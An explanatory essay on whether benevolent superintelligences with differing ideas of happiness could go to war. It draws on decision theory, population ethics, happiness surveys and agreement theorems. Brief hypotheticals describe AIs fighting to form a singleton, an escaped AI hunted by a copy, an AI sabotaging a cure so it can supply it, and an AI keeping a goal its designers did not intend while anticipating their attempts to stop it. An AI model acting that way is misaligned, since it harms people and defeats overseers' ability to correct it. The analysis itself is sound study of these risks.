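# War between superintelligences that all aim at human happiness

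## The claim that benevolent superintelligences could fight

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. Two or more superintelligences that each aim to make people happy might go to war with each other over how to do it. Much of the writing on the dangers of superintelligence is instead about a single AI whose goals have nothing to do with human welfare.

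Suppose one AI plans to alter human brains so that people feel content whatever happens to them. Another also wants people to be happy, but refuses to take away their power to choose how they live. Either could carry out its plan if it were the only AI, but they cannot both succeed, because a person's brain cannot be both altered and left untouched. The claim that two such AIs might fight comes from *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018), which catalogues several dozen ways AI could kill off humanity or end civilisation.

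### Goals, utilities and war

An agent's final goal is what it wants for its own sake. A method is a plan for reaching that goal, such as reforming society or changing brains directly. A benevolent AI is one whose final goal is human happiness or welfare, under some reading of those words. Turchin and Denkenberger also call such an AI "friendly", and they apply the label loosely. Their usual example of a benevolent AI gone wrong is a machine that measures happiness by counting smiles and so covers the universe with printed smiles.

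A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Hibbard (2015) notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that such a function can express any preferences that are complete (the agent can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C). He adds that these can include preferences that come from rules. So the AI that refuses to override human choice has a utility function, as does the AI that maximises contentment. The first AI's function gives very low numbers to worlds in which someone has overridden people's choices.

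Here is how the two AIs might score three peaceful worlds:

| How people end up living | Utility for the brain-altering AI | Utility for the choice-preserving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Every brain altered | 100 | 0 |
| Brains altered only for those who ask | 60 | 80 |
| No brain altered | 30 | 100 |

Each column has its own scale, so the middle row does not show that one AI likes that world more than the other does.

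Agents rarely know for certain what a plan will lead to. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its credence in that outcome (the probability it gives it), adds up the results, and picks the plan with the highest total. Suppose the two AIs consider fighting. Each gives itself an even chance of winning, the damage would lower each one's utility by 20 points, and the winner would impose its favourite world. Counting the damage, the brain-altering AI would end up with 80 if it won and 10 if it lost, so fighting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 10 = 45. For the choice-preserving AI, the expected utility is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (−20) = 30. Both AIs would get more from the outcome in the middle row of the table, which involves no fight.

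That makes the fight a candidate for what *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) calls costly conflict, an interaction that ends in one outcome when all the agents involved would have preferred another. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) The paper applies this test once everyone knows the outcome. The example passes whichever AI wins. If the brain-altering AI wins, for instance, it has 80 and the loser has −20, and both would have preferred the same altered world without the war, at 100 and 0.

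A workable definition of war between AIs is an attempt by one AI to disable, destroy or forcibly change another. In a 2017 thread on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, under the post *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, one commenter defined going to war more narrowly, as an attempt to turn off another agent. Someone objected that hardly any human war has lasted until one side ceased to exist. The reply drew on Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, and said that to make war is to change the opponent's will without negotiation. Deletion is one way to do that, along with threats, torture and rewriting the opponent's goals.

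A war between AIs is not necessarily wasteful. If one AI could switch off its rival without losing anything and then get everything it wanted, that would be a war, but no other outcome would be better for both AIs. Conflict can also be wasteful without a war, since two AIs that put many resources into defences against each other may both end up worse off even if neither ever attacks.

### Where the claim comes from

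Turchin and Denkenberger expect that if several AIs become superintelligent at about the same time, they will either share the world peacefully or fight until one of them, or a small group, forms a singleton, a single power that governs everything. The fighting could be a cyber war, an economic war of attrition or a hot war, and it could change from one kind to another whenever a side saw an advantage in doing so. They think a hot war would be the most dangerous for people because its side effects could reach the whole surface of the Earth, just as nuclear winter and fallout would reach countries that had no part in a nuclear exchange. Most of this concerns AIs in general, but they add that two human-friendly AIs might have incompatible ideas of the good and of how to reach it, and they point to the wars between Christian countries during the Reformation.

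The fuller statement comes later in the paper, under the heading "Conflict between types of friendliness", and starts with kinds of benevolent AI that would be "perfectly fine if each existed alone". One AI might care only about humans and another about every living thing on Earth, and the first could look purely evil to the second. Or a Kantian AI that would protect people's moral autonomy might face an "invasive happiness" AI that would want to build a paradise for everyone. The Kantian AI is named after Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher whose categorical imperative is to act only on principles you could will everyone to follow.

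The "perfectly fine" fits poorly with the passage just before it, which lists ways a well-meaning AI could go disastrously wrong. These include making people happy by wireheading (stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly) and redesigning their brains while ignoring their will. People might lose love or creativity as a result. On that account, an invasive happiness AI would be a calamity even without a rival, and a Kantian AI would have good reason to resist it.

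The paper claims that two or more AIs that aim to bring happiness to humans could clash, or even go to war, "about how it could be done". According to the paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that works on the theory of safe AI, thinks such agents could show each other their source code and build a united utility function from it. But source code could be faked, and it is harder to predict how several superintelligences will interact than to predict one.

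Their account of MIRI's view goes further than the work they cite for it. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) prove that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. LaVictoire and colleagues do not construct a united utility function, and they describe the perfectly reliable exchange of code as artificial.

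Merging does come up in the LessWrong thread, as does a blunter version of the claim. One of the paper's two authors probably took part, since a comment there calls "Levels of self-improvement" "my text", and Turchin and Denkenberger have a 2017 manuscript of that name. One commenter argued that any source code could be faked, and that the more advanced two agents are, the harder it will be for them to prove their values to each other. The commenter had once concluded from this that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, but admitted that this was too strong. By 2018 the claim was only that such agents could go to war.

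The thread also includes a story, absent from the paper, about two benevolent superintelligences. One suspects that the other is secretly a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal, and spends resources on making its own power supply harder to attack. This starts an arms race that could lead to war. The conflict arises from suspicion rather than any disagreement about happiness, whereas in the paper it arises from a dispute over method.

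Turchin and Denkenberger write in their conclusion that the risk of conflict between two benevolent AIs has "generally been ignored". They say AI wars in general were neglected because most people in AI safety in 2018 expected the first AI to improve itself so fast that it would never have a rival, while some others expected several AIs that would negotiate well and merge into one.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) later gave a related mathematical example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. Two AI agents together provide a service that is only as good as its weaker half. Each agent cares almost entirely about the quality of the whole, as humanity does, but gets a small bonus for supplying the lower-quality half. The only equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither agent gains by changing its choice alone) is for both to supply the worst quality possible. This does not model the war that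 Turchin and Denkenberger had in mind, because neither agent attacks the other and their goals differ slightly. It does give an exact case in which two agents with nearly perfect goals reach a terrible result together.

### The argument step by step

Turchin and Denkenberger do not set out their reasoning as premises and a conclusion. Written out that way, and with the gaps filled, it runs:

1. Several superintelligences exist at the same time, none of them strong enough to ignore the others, and each has human happiness as its final goal.
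2. That shared description of the goal leaves room for dispute, either over what happiness is or over which method best produces it.
3. Intelligence, however great, does not remove the dispute.
4. The AIs reach no bargain, meaning no compromise or division of the world that each would accept and keep to.
5. They cannot rely on a merger of their goals either, because neither can trust what the other reveals about its own.
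6. So a war between them is possible.

They support the first premise with a rough calculation. If about a hundred teams are working towards general AI and their successes are evenly spread over two years, about seven days separate one success from the next. An AI has to test each new version of itself as it improves, so a week may be too short for the leader to get decisively ahead, in which case several AIs would rise together. They add that a rival could also appear if an AI escapes, because its owners probably still have its source code and could launch a copy to hunt it down. The calculation concerns only how many AIs there will be, and it is a further assumption that all of them are benevolent.

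The second premise covers two kinds of disagreement, which the paper does not distinguish. A war "about how it could be done" sounds like a disagreement over method between AIs that want the same thing. The Kantian AI and the invasive happiness AI look more like agents that want different things and use the same word for them. The difference matters because evidence about what works could settle a disagreement over method, but it is much less clear that any evidence could settle one over what happiness is.

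Premises 3 and 4 do not appear in the passage, but the argument needs them. Without premise 3, two superintelligences might reason their way to agreement. Premise 4 has to address what Clifton and colleagues call the inefficiency puzzle of war, the question of why clever, rational agents would fight when fighting leaves every side worse off than necessary. Premise 5 is the one that Turchin and Denkenberger do argue for, in the remark about faked source code. A bargain and a merger are separate ways out of a war. A bargain leaves two AIs with two utility functions, each AI accepting less than it wanted, whereas a merger leaves both with a single shared utility function.

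The conclusion is only that war is possible. Turchin and Denkenberger give no probability for it, and they leave the relative likelihood of all the risks in their catalogue to future work. The premises need not be certain or even likely to support this conclusion, as long as they could all be true together. Anyone who claims that such a war is probable has to defend each premise in a much stronger form.

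Their remark that several interacting superintelligences are harder to predict than one is a separate claim. The six steps neither imply it nor depend on it. Several superintelligences might live in peace even though their joint behaviour is hard to predict, or a war between two of them might be easy to foresee.

Hibbard had already made a similar point about prediction. He imagined several superintelligent systems, each serving its own owners or clients. They might value outcomes differently and work from different models of the world, since each would know best the part its owner controlled. He expected them to compete, and thought the outcome would be very difficult to predict, except that it would depend on the values of the people they served. He also thought they might share their models and negotiate a common utility function, and he called the choice between one superintelligence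 and many "a real dilemma". Turchin and Denkenberger extended the concern from AIs that serve different people to AIs that are all supposed to work for everyone.

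## How one goal, human happiness, can mean different things

Telling an AI to make humans happy does not fully specify its utility function. The AI still needs an account of what happiness is, a list of whose happiness counts, a way of adding it up across people and a rule about consent. Each of these could be filled in by several serious answers, and different combinations of answers give different utility functions. Two AIs given the same instruction could therefore rank outcomes differently.

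### Four accounts of happiness

Hedonists hold that happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain. Other philosophers say it is life satisfaction, a person's favourable judgement of their own life as a whole. Desire theorists think a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think goods such as knowledge, friendship and freedom make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. An appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) sets out the pleasure, desire and objective-list views as rival theories of what makes someone's life go best. Philosophers often use "well-being" for how well a life goes and "happiness" only for pleasure or life satisfaction, but an instruction to an AI to promote human happiness could easily mean any of the four.

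Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known thought experiment for telling the accounts apart. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you believe that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. A hedonist has to rate this above almost any real life, and so does someone who cares only about life satisfaction, because the person in the tank is delighted with their life. But a person who wanted to write a novel, and not just to feel as if they were writing one, does not get what they wanted. On an objective-list account, life in the tank lacks friendship and achievement.

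Nozick expected most people to refuse the experience machine, and concluded that things matter to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they were already in the machine and could return to their real lives. When he didn't describe those lives, close to half chose to stay. People may refuse Nozick's machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. This is a problem for an AI that aims to follow people's preferences, because it might get one answer before it plugs them in and another afterwards.

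Direct brain stimulation is a cruder case. Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, points out that an AI could maximise happiness by implanting electrodes that keep everyone in a state of "vacuous, drooling euphoria". For a hedonist this is at least as good as the experience machine. But someone in a stupor may make no judgement about their life, so pleasure and life satisfaction, which lead to the same conclusion about the machine, can lead to different ones here. Stimulation can also separate pleasure from wanting. When Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein (1991) stimulated the hypothalamus of rats, the animals ate more, but their facial reactions to tastes showed no sign that they liked the food any better. An AI that took eager behaviour as proof of pleasure could therefore make people crave things without enjoying them more.

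Parfit's appendix also contains a hard case for the desire account. Someone offers to addict you to a drug and give you a free supply for life. You will wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which is painful only if it goes unmet. The drug gives no pleasure. If what counts is the sum of satisfied desires, the addiction improves your life, because it adds a very strong desire every day and then satisfies it. Parfit thought this conclusion plainly wrong, and a desire theorist can avoid it by counting only desires about how one's life goes as a whole. An AI designed without that restriction could raise the sum much more easily by giving people new desires that are easy to satisfy than by satisfying the ones they already have.

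Turchin and Denkenberger's "invasive happiness" AI would create a different world depending on how it defines happiness. If it aims at pleasure, it might choose permanent euphoria. If it aims at life satisfaction, it could change whatever in the brain makes people rate their lives highly, while leaving them alert. If it aims at satisfied desires, it could make people want exactly what they already have. If it aims at an objective list of goods, it might make education and medicine compulsory, unless freedom is on the list. Two invasive AIs that define happiness differently could therefore conflict with each other as well as with the Kantian one.

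The Kantian AI can aim at human happiness even though Kant denied that morality rests on it. He thought we have a duty to promote the happiness of others, largely as they themselves understand it. In a 1793 essay, he also objected to governments that treat their subjects as children and decide for them how to be happy. An AI built on these views could count a person's happiness only when that person has sought it in their own way. Prinzing reaches a similar view for a different reason. He considers autonomy an important part of well-being, so he expects an AI that loved humanity to be strongly averse to imposing a foreign idea of the good on people.

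### Whose happiness, and with whose consent

Two AIs that agree completely about what makes a person happy can still disagree about how many people there should be. For example, one world might have 10 billion people, each with a happiness of 80, and another a trillion people, each with a happiness of 1. The totals are 800 billion and 1,000 billion, so an AI that maximises total happiness prefers the larger population, even though those people are barely happy. Parfit called this result the Repugnant Conclusion. An AI that maximises average happiness prefers the smaller population, but it would also prefer that a happy person never be born if they would be less happy than average. The AI maximising the total might try to fill other planets with people, while the one maximising the average might try to limit births.

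A related choice is whether to count people who do not exist yet. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". If a blissful generation were going to die out because it had no children, an AI with Narveson's view would have no reason to prevent this for the sake of the people who would never be born. An AI that counts future people could consider the extinction the worst thing that ever happened.

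The goal also depends on whose happiness counts. Prinzing asks whether an AI that loved humanity should also love foetuses, people in irreversible comas, animals and extraterrestrials. If it included foetuses and animals to be on the safe side, it might prevent abortions and meat eating, which many people would see as a wrongful imposition. Turchin and Denkenberger think humans would probably be fine under either an AI that cared only about humans or one that cared about every living being on Earth. That seems optimistic for the second AI, since humans are a tiny share of living beings. Elsewhere in the same paper, they warn that an AI with too wide an idea of "humans" might wipe out humanity as a threat to possible future non-human civilisations. Whether people would be fine depends on how much weight the AI gives to each kind of creature.

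Consent is hard to apply even for an AI that takes it seriously. Turchin and Denkenberger mention an AI that leaves people some free will but gives them effective tools for brain stimulation, so that they wirehead themselves. The AI has done nothing wrong if autonomy means that nobody alters a brain without permission, but if autonomy means that people remain able to make choices, the AI has let them destroy their own. Kant counted stupefying oneself with drink as a breach of duty to oneself, so a strictly Kantian AI might well forbid what a consent-based AI would allow. A superintelligence could also probably talk most people into agreeing to almost anything, and two AIs that both require consent could disagree about whether agreement obtained that way counts.

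### Where the measures already part

Researchers mostly study happiness by asking people about it, and the answers depend on the question. The evidence covers only two of the four accounts, pleasure and life satisfaction, and it consists of self-reports.

Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton (2010) used survey data from the United States to compare how people rated their lives with how they felt day to day. People with higher incomes rated their lives more highly all the way up the income scale. Their emotional well-being, measured with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, also rose with income but flattened out somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth (2021) found no such flattening when he asked people at various moments how they felt and let them answer on a continuous scale.

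The two sides then worked on Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as the third party. *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reports that the yes-or-no questions had hit a ceiling and could not distinguish degrees of happiness. It also reports that the flattening is real but occurs only among the least happy 20% of people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, happiness in the least happy group rises with income up to $100,000 and then stops rising. In the middle group it keeps rising steadily, and among the happiest people it rises faster above $100,000 than below.

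This revision weakens the original contrast between feelings and life evaluations, because on a finer scale most people's feelings improve with income too. It also shows how much the form of a question can matter. An AI that relied on the 2010 measure might stop trying to raise incomes at about $90,000, while one that relied on the continuous scale would continue. Neither AI should treat the figures as a guide to how money affects happiness. Rohrer and Wenz (2024) object, in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, that the paper's interpretation depends on two assumptions: that the data identify the effect of income itself, and that people keep roughly the same place in the happiness ranking when their incomes change.

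Comparisons between countries show a wider gap. The World Happiness Report, a yearly study of survey answers from around the world, ranks countries by a single question that does not mention happiness. People imagine a ladder whose top step is the best possible life for them and whose bottom step is the worst, and say which step they are on. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest rankings, based on answers from 2023 to 2025. Finland comes first with 7.764 out of 10, and eight of the top ten countries are Western industrial ones. When the paper ranks countries by positive emotions instead, the top ten has six countries from Latin America, two from Southeast Asia, one from sub-Saharan Africa and one from Western Europe.

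Gallup's *What Is the World's Emotional Temperature?* lists the countries where the most people said in 2024 that they had felt enjoyment during a lot of the previous day. Here are the top five, with the places that Helliwell and colleagues give them for life evaluation:

| Country | Felt enjoyment yesterday | Life evaluation (0–10) | Rank for life evaluation, out of 147 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 93% | 7.539 | 3 |
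| Paraguay | 92% | 6.198 | 57 |
| Indonesia | 91% | 5.617 | 87 |
| Mexico | 90% | 6.972 | 12 |
| Guatemala | 88% | 6.533 | 42 |

The sampling error is at least two percentage points, so the order within the enjoyment column means little. The ladder scores differ more clearly, with Denmark and Indonesia almost two points apart. Still, Denmark does very well on both measures, so a high place on one does not rule out a high place on the other.

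Countries also rank differently depending on which feeling is measured. In Senegal, which comes 107th for life evaluation, 91% of people had smiled or laughed a lot the day before, but 61% had been in physical pain, the third-highest figure in the world. Kazakhstan had the lowest share of worried people, at 13%, but also one of the lowest shares who had smiled or laughed a lot, at 47%. An AI that wanted to maximise laughter and an AI that wanted to minimise worry would try to imitate different countries. Asking people directly whether they are happy gives yet another order. Aaj News' *World's happiest country?* reports a 2026 Ipsos poll of 29 countries in which Indonesia came first, with 85% of people calling themselves very or rather happy.

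Some of these differences may come from how people in different cultures answer surveys rather than from how they feel. But the measures also differ in what they correlate with. Helliwell and colleagues compared national averages from 155 countries and found that a doubling of income per head is associated with a ladder score about 0.2 points higher, but with no significant change in positive emotions. If another 10% of a country's people are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, the ladder score is higher by about 1.5% of its scale, and positive emotions by almost 4% of theirs. Helliwell and colleagues warn against reading these figures as simple cause and effect, because happier people may also become healthier and richer.

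The measures have also diverged over time. Helliwell and colleagues found that between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, life evaluations rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries and fell in 41. But negative emotions have become more common in every region of the world, and Gallup's *Emotional Wellbeing* reports that most positive experiences have changed little in two decades. An AI trying to make people happy over those years could have judged the period a success or a failure, depending on the measure it used.

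The World Happiness Report prefers life evaluations because they are more stable than emotions and differ more between countries. These are good reasons to choose a survey question, but they do not settle what an AI should maximise. The report's website also says that health, wealth and relationships are good because they help us to feel good, which sounds closer to hedonism than to life evaluation.

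### Why strong optimisation widens the gap

For most practical purposes, the differences between these accounts of happiness matter little. Many ordinary policies affect things that every account values, so the accounts agree about them. Curing a painful disease, for example, makes people feel better and rate their lives more highly, gives them something they want and improves their health.

Suppose that one AI scores policies by people's average pleasure, and another by how satisfied people would be with their lives if they knew all the facts. There are four policies to choose from, and the scores are invented:

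| Policy | Average pleasure | Informed life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 50 | 50 |
| Cure chronic pain | 60 | 62 |
| Cure chronic pain and end poverty | 70 | 75 |
| Keep everyone in permanent electrode euphoria | 100 | 5 |

The AIs rank the first three policies the same way, so engineers who tested them only on those three could not tell them apart by their choices. Once electrode euphoria becomes possible, the first AI prefers it to everything else and the second thinks it is by far the worst option, though neither AI's goal has changed. They had nothing to fight over before the technology existed. Now they do, but how far goals differ is only one factor in whether a fight is worth the losses.

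Part of the explanation is statistical. If policies' scores on two measures follow bell curves with a very high correlation of 0.9, the best of 100 random policies on the first measure will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on it and about 2.3 above average on the second. For the best of a million, the figures are about 4.9 and 4.4. The gap has roughly doubled, and more often than not a different policy will now come first on each measure. But the best policy on the first measure is still excellent on the second, so a bigger search alone does not produce anything like the fourth row of the table.

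Health, safety and company raise both pleasure and life satisfaction, but only up to a point, since nobody can be healthier than perfectly healthy. After that, a pleasure-maximising AI can make progress only through things that raise pleasure but not life satisfaction. It will also give up some health, safety or company if doing so increases pleasure overall. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that a system which optimises a few variables will often push the ones left out of its objective to extreme values. The first AI in the table leaves out people's informed judgement of their own lives.

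A superintelligence is more likely than a weaker AI to have such options, because it can invent technologies and change the world on a large scale. Two AIs could therefore cooperate for years on medicine and poverty, and conflict only once they were powerful enough to redesign people. Even then, they might not conflict. If something ruled out changes to the brain, both AIs in the table would choose to cure chronic pain and end poverty.

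### Who has to make people happy

Two AIs could agree on everything so far and still have different goals. "People are happy" is an agent-neutral goal because it gives every agent who has it the same aim. "I make people happy" and "my users are happy" are agent-relative, because "I" and "my" refer to someone different for each agent. Two copies of one program, both instructed to make their users happy, would have different goals if they had different users. Hibbard's superintelligent systems, which each served their own owners or clients, had agent-relative goals.

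Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* that agents who each put their own people first can all do worse by their own standards. In one case, two parents cannot communicate, and each can save either their own child from a harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Whatever the other parent does, a parent's own child is better off if that parent saves it. But if both parents save their own child, both children suffer the greater harm. If each had saved the other's child, both would have suffered only the lesser one.

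The case carries over to AIs. Suppose each of two AIs controls a resource that would give its own users 2 units of happiness or its rival's users 3, perhaps because each happens to hold medicine that the other's users need more:

| | Second AI helps its own users | Second AI helps the first AI's users |
|---|---|---|
| **First AI helps its own users** | 2 for each group | 5 for the first AI's users, 0 for the second's |
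| **First AI helps the second AI's users** | 0 for the first AI's users, 5 for the second's | 3 for each group |

An AI that cares only about its own users gains 2 units by helping them, whatever the other AI does. Two such AIs therefore produce 2 units for each group of users, when each group could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, even though both AIs aim to make people happy. AIs with the agent-neutral goal of maximising everyone's happiness, no matter whose users benefit, would send the medicine where it does more good, which raises the total from 4 to 6.

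Parfit called a theory with this defect "directly collectively self-defeating" and argued that an agent-neutral theory cannot have it. Agents with a common aim could still coordinate badly for other reasons. The small bonus in Conitzer and Oesterheld's example was also agent-relative, since each agent got it for its own contribution.

A goal of respecting autonomy can also be of either kind. "I never override anyone's choices" is agent-relative. Nozick called such a rule a side constraint and distinguished it from the aim of minimizing the total number of violations. If another AI were about to alter a million brains against their owners' will, an AI bound by the side constraint would refuse to sedate even one innocent person to stop it, while an AI that minimized violations would sedate that person and a thousand more if it had to. The choice-preserving AI in the earlier example was closer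 to the second kind, because it gave low utility to any world in which someone had overridden people's choices. Turchin and Denkenberger write that their Kantian AI would seek to preserve moral autonomy, which suggests the same.

One test of an AI's goal is whether it would be content for a rival to do the job. The test assumes that the rival would produce exactly the same happiness in the same people, so that the two AIs have nothing else to disagree about. An AI that wants people to be happy would be content, and might even switch itself off if it was using resources that people needed. An AI that wants to be the one that makes people happy would not be content, and might sabotage a cure so that it could supply the cure itself. An AI that cares about its own users would be content as long as the rival looked after them equally well.

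To tell whether an AI needs to be in charge, it helps to imagine a rival that shares its idea of happiness, because the real rival may not. The Kantian AI would object if the invasive AI took over, but because of what would happen to people, not because of who gets to help them. If it would gladly hand its work to another Kantian AI, it does not need to be in charge itself.

### Would a superintelligence know what people meant?

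A superintelligence can know what someone meant without aiming at it. It would probably understand that someone who asked it to make people happy did not want electrodes in every brain, which is why a common objection holds that it would never make these mistakes. But a tax lawyer may understand exactly what a legislator was trying to achieve and still use the loophole, because the lawyer's job is to lower the client's bill. Similarly, if an AI's utility function rewards pleasure, learning that its designers meant something richer would not change its goal, though it might help the AI predict that they will try to stop it.

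The obvious remedy is to build an AI that aims at what people meant, or at what is good for them, and let it work out the details. Prinzing proposes giving an AI the final goal of loving humanity. As it grew more intelligent, it would understand both love and well-being better. He admits that this works only if the AI has sensible views about well-being, since a religious zealot might sincerely think that converting someone by force was good for them. He replies that the zealot's beliefs are clearly false, that psychology and philosophy have already revealed a good deal about well-being, and that a superintelligence could be expected to know more.

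Research of that kind can show what raises pleasure or life satisfaction. It may not be able to show which matters more when they conflict, or how much either should give way to autonomy. Prinzing himself writes that a father's love for his daughter may lead him to take an active part in her development or to step back and let her struggle, depending on what he believes she needs. Two loving AIs with different beliefs about what people need could behave very much like the invasive AI and the Kantian one.

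Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) relies less on the AI's own view of the good. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act only where those wishes agree. The most promising form of the objection is that two AIs following this procedure in the same way, starting from the same people, would have the same goal.

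People mean different things by happiness, and nobody knows how far their wishes would agree even if everyone knew more and thought more clearly. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a procedure for working out these idealised wishes might settle on values shared by tribal societies, including pleasure in killing and war, or might not settle at all. It could also end up with the values of one group, such as liberal white men or Chinese communists. Designers would have to decide whose wishes to include, how much to idealise them and how much agreement to require before the AI acts. Suppose one team requires near-unanimity and another a two-thirds majority. If 70% of idealised people would welcome painless changes to everyone's brains, only the second team's AI would make them.

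## How agents with identical goals can still clash

Suppose two benevolent AIs, A and B, have the same utility function. They agree about what happiness is, whose happiness counts, how to add it up and what consent requires, and neither minds which of them does the work. They can still disagree about facts, especially about which method will succeed. They can also agree about every fact and still interfere with each other, because neither knows what the other is about to do.

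### A disagreement over method

The AIs can choose between two methods. Better medicine and schooling would certainly produce a welfare of 6. A permanent change to everyone's brain would produce 10 if it worked and 0 if it didn't. A gives the brain change an 80% chance of working, and B gives it a 40% chance.

| | Safe method | Irreversible method |
|---|---|---|
| **What A expects** | 6 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
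| **What B expects** | 6 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

A prefers the irreversible method and B prefers the safe one. An agent with a credence of exactly 0.6 would be indifferent. A expects the world to lose 2 points of welfare if the safe method is used, and B expects the same loss if the irreversible one is used. So each has a reason to block the other, even though neither wants anything for itself.

A fight would do damage, and because the AIs have the same utility function, both count all of the damage as a loss. Suppose each has an even chance of winning. A then expects 7 from a fight, minus the damage, and 6 from giving in. B expects 5 minus the damage, and 4 from giving in. So each would rather fight than give in if the damage were less than 1 point. A coin toss would give them the same chances without the damage, so the disagreement does not by itself explain a war. But it shows that AIs with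 the same goal may be unwilling to give way to each other.

If both AIs knew whether the irreversible method would work, they would want the same thing. Avoiding a clash depends on getting close enough to agreement before one of them acts.

### Why honest reasoners should agree

An agent's prior is the set of credences it has before it gets any evidence. Its posterior for an event is its credence after taking its evidence into account. Something is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the agents have quite different evidence. The proof assumes that both agents are Bayesians, meaning that they revise their credences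 by the rules of probability. They also have to trust what they tell each other, because otherwise an announcement would not make a credence common knowledge.

The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between A and B. If it is common knowledge that A's credence is 0.8, then A's credence must be 0.8 in every situation in the set, even though A's evidence differs between them. Its average over the set is therefore also 0.8. The same reasoning gives 0.4 for B. But A and B have the same prior, and one prior cannot give an event two different probabilities over the same set of situations. So credences of 0.8 and 0.4 cannot both be common knowledge.

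Two agents can know each other's credences and still disagree. In an example of Aumann's, there are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4. A learns only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. B learns only whether it is state 4. The event is "state 1 or state 4", and the true state is 1, so A's credence in the event is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. Each knows the other's credence, but B cannot rule out state 3, where A would not know whether B's credence was 1/3 or 1.

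Their credences converge once they talk. B announces 1/3, which rules out state 4 for both of them. A replies that its credence is still 1/2. A's credence would have dropped to 0 in state 3, so B rules out that state too and moves to 1/2. According to *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024), John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that exchanges like this always end in agreement after a finite number of rounds if the number of possible states is finite.

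Sharing evidence could also settle the dispute over the irreversible method. Suppose both AIs began by treating every success rate as equally likely, and each has run three independent simulations of the method. Each AI's probability that the next attempt will work is then (successes + 1) / (trials + 2). A saw three successes, which gives 4/5, or 0.8. B saw one, which gives 2/5, or 0.4. If they pool their results, they have four successes in six trials, which gives 5/8, or 0.625. The irreversible method then has an expected welfare of 6.25, slightly more than the safe one, so B now prefers it too.

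*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson 2005) proves that two agents with a common prior can, with high probability, agree to within ε about any quantity between 0 and 1 after exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits. To agree within 0.1, they need something like 100 bits, give or take a constant factor. The number does not depend on how much the agents know, so two superintelligences with enormous stores of private evidence would need no more bits than two weather forecasters would. Aaronson writes that he had expected such conversations to take impossibly long, and had thought this would explain why honest, rational people disagree.

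Approximate agreement is also nearly as good as exact agreement here. With credences of 0.61 and 0.59, the AIs would still prefer different methods, but each would expect to lose only 0.1 if the other prevailed. Fighting would be worthwhile only if it caused almost no loss.

Aran Nayebi extended the analysis to many agents and many questions, first in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) and then in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). He does not assume a common prior. In the worst case, N agents who have to agree on M questions must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. This bound doubles when the number of questions doubles, and it is 25 times as high for ten agents as for two. It is relatively low for two AIs that disagree about a handful of methods.

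Computing power could be a bigger obstacle than communication. Nayebi calculates an upper bound of about 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps for two agents with limited computing power who share a prior and need only very rough agreement on one question. That is vastly more than the number of atoms in the universe, but the bound is for a general-purpose procedure in which the agents have to pass for perfect Bayesians. Two AIs that handed each other their simulation results would reach agreement much faster.

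AIs can also agree on a worse choice than they would make if they shared their evidence. Suppose the irreversible method works only if two laboratory tests give the same result, each test is equally likely to come out positive or negative, and each AI has seen one of them. Both have a credence of 0.5 that the method works, so they agree as soon as they compare credences, and they choose the safe method. If they had compared test results instead, they would have known whether the method works, and half the time they would have got 10 rather than 6. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who tell each other only which action they think best. The value of the action they settle on can fall exponentially as the problem demands more communication. This kind of agreement would prevent a clash, but it might not make people any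 better off.

### Where the priors come from

If the AIs have pooled all their evidence and still have credences of 0.8 and 0.4, they must have had different priors. Talking won't help, because neither can tell the other anything new. Nayebi's procedure wouldn't help either. It starts without a common prior, but it makes progress only when one of the AIs learns something from a message.

The economist John Harsanyi thought this situation could not arise between rational people, since people with the same information would have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann saw that his own theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. Aumann didn't think this was conclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic errors.

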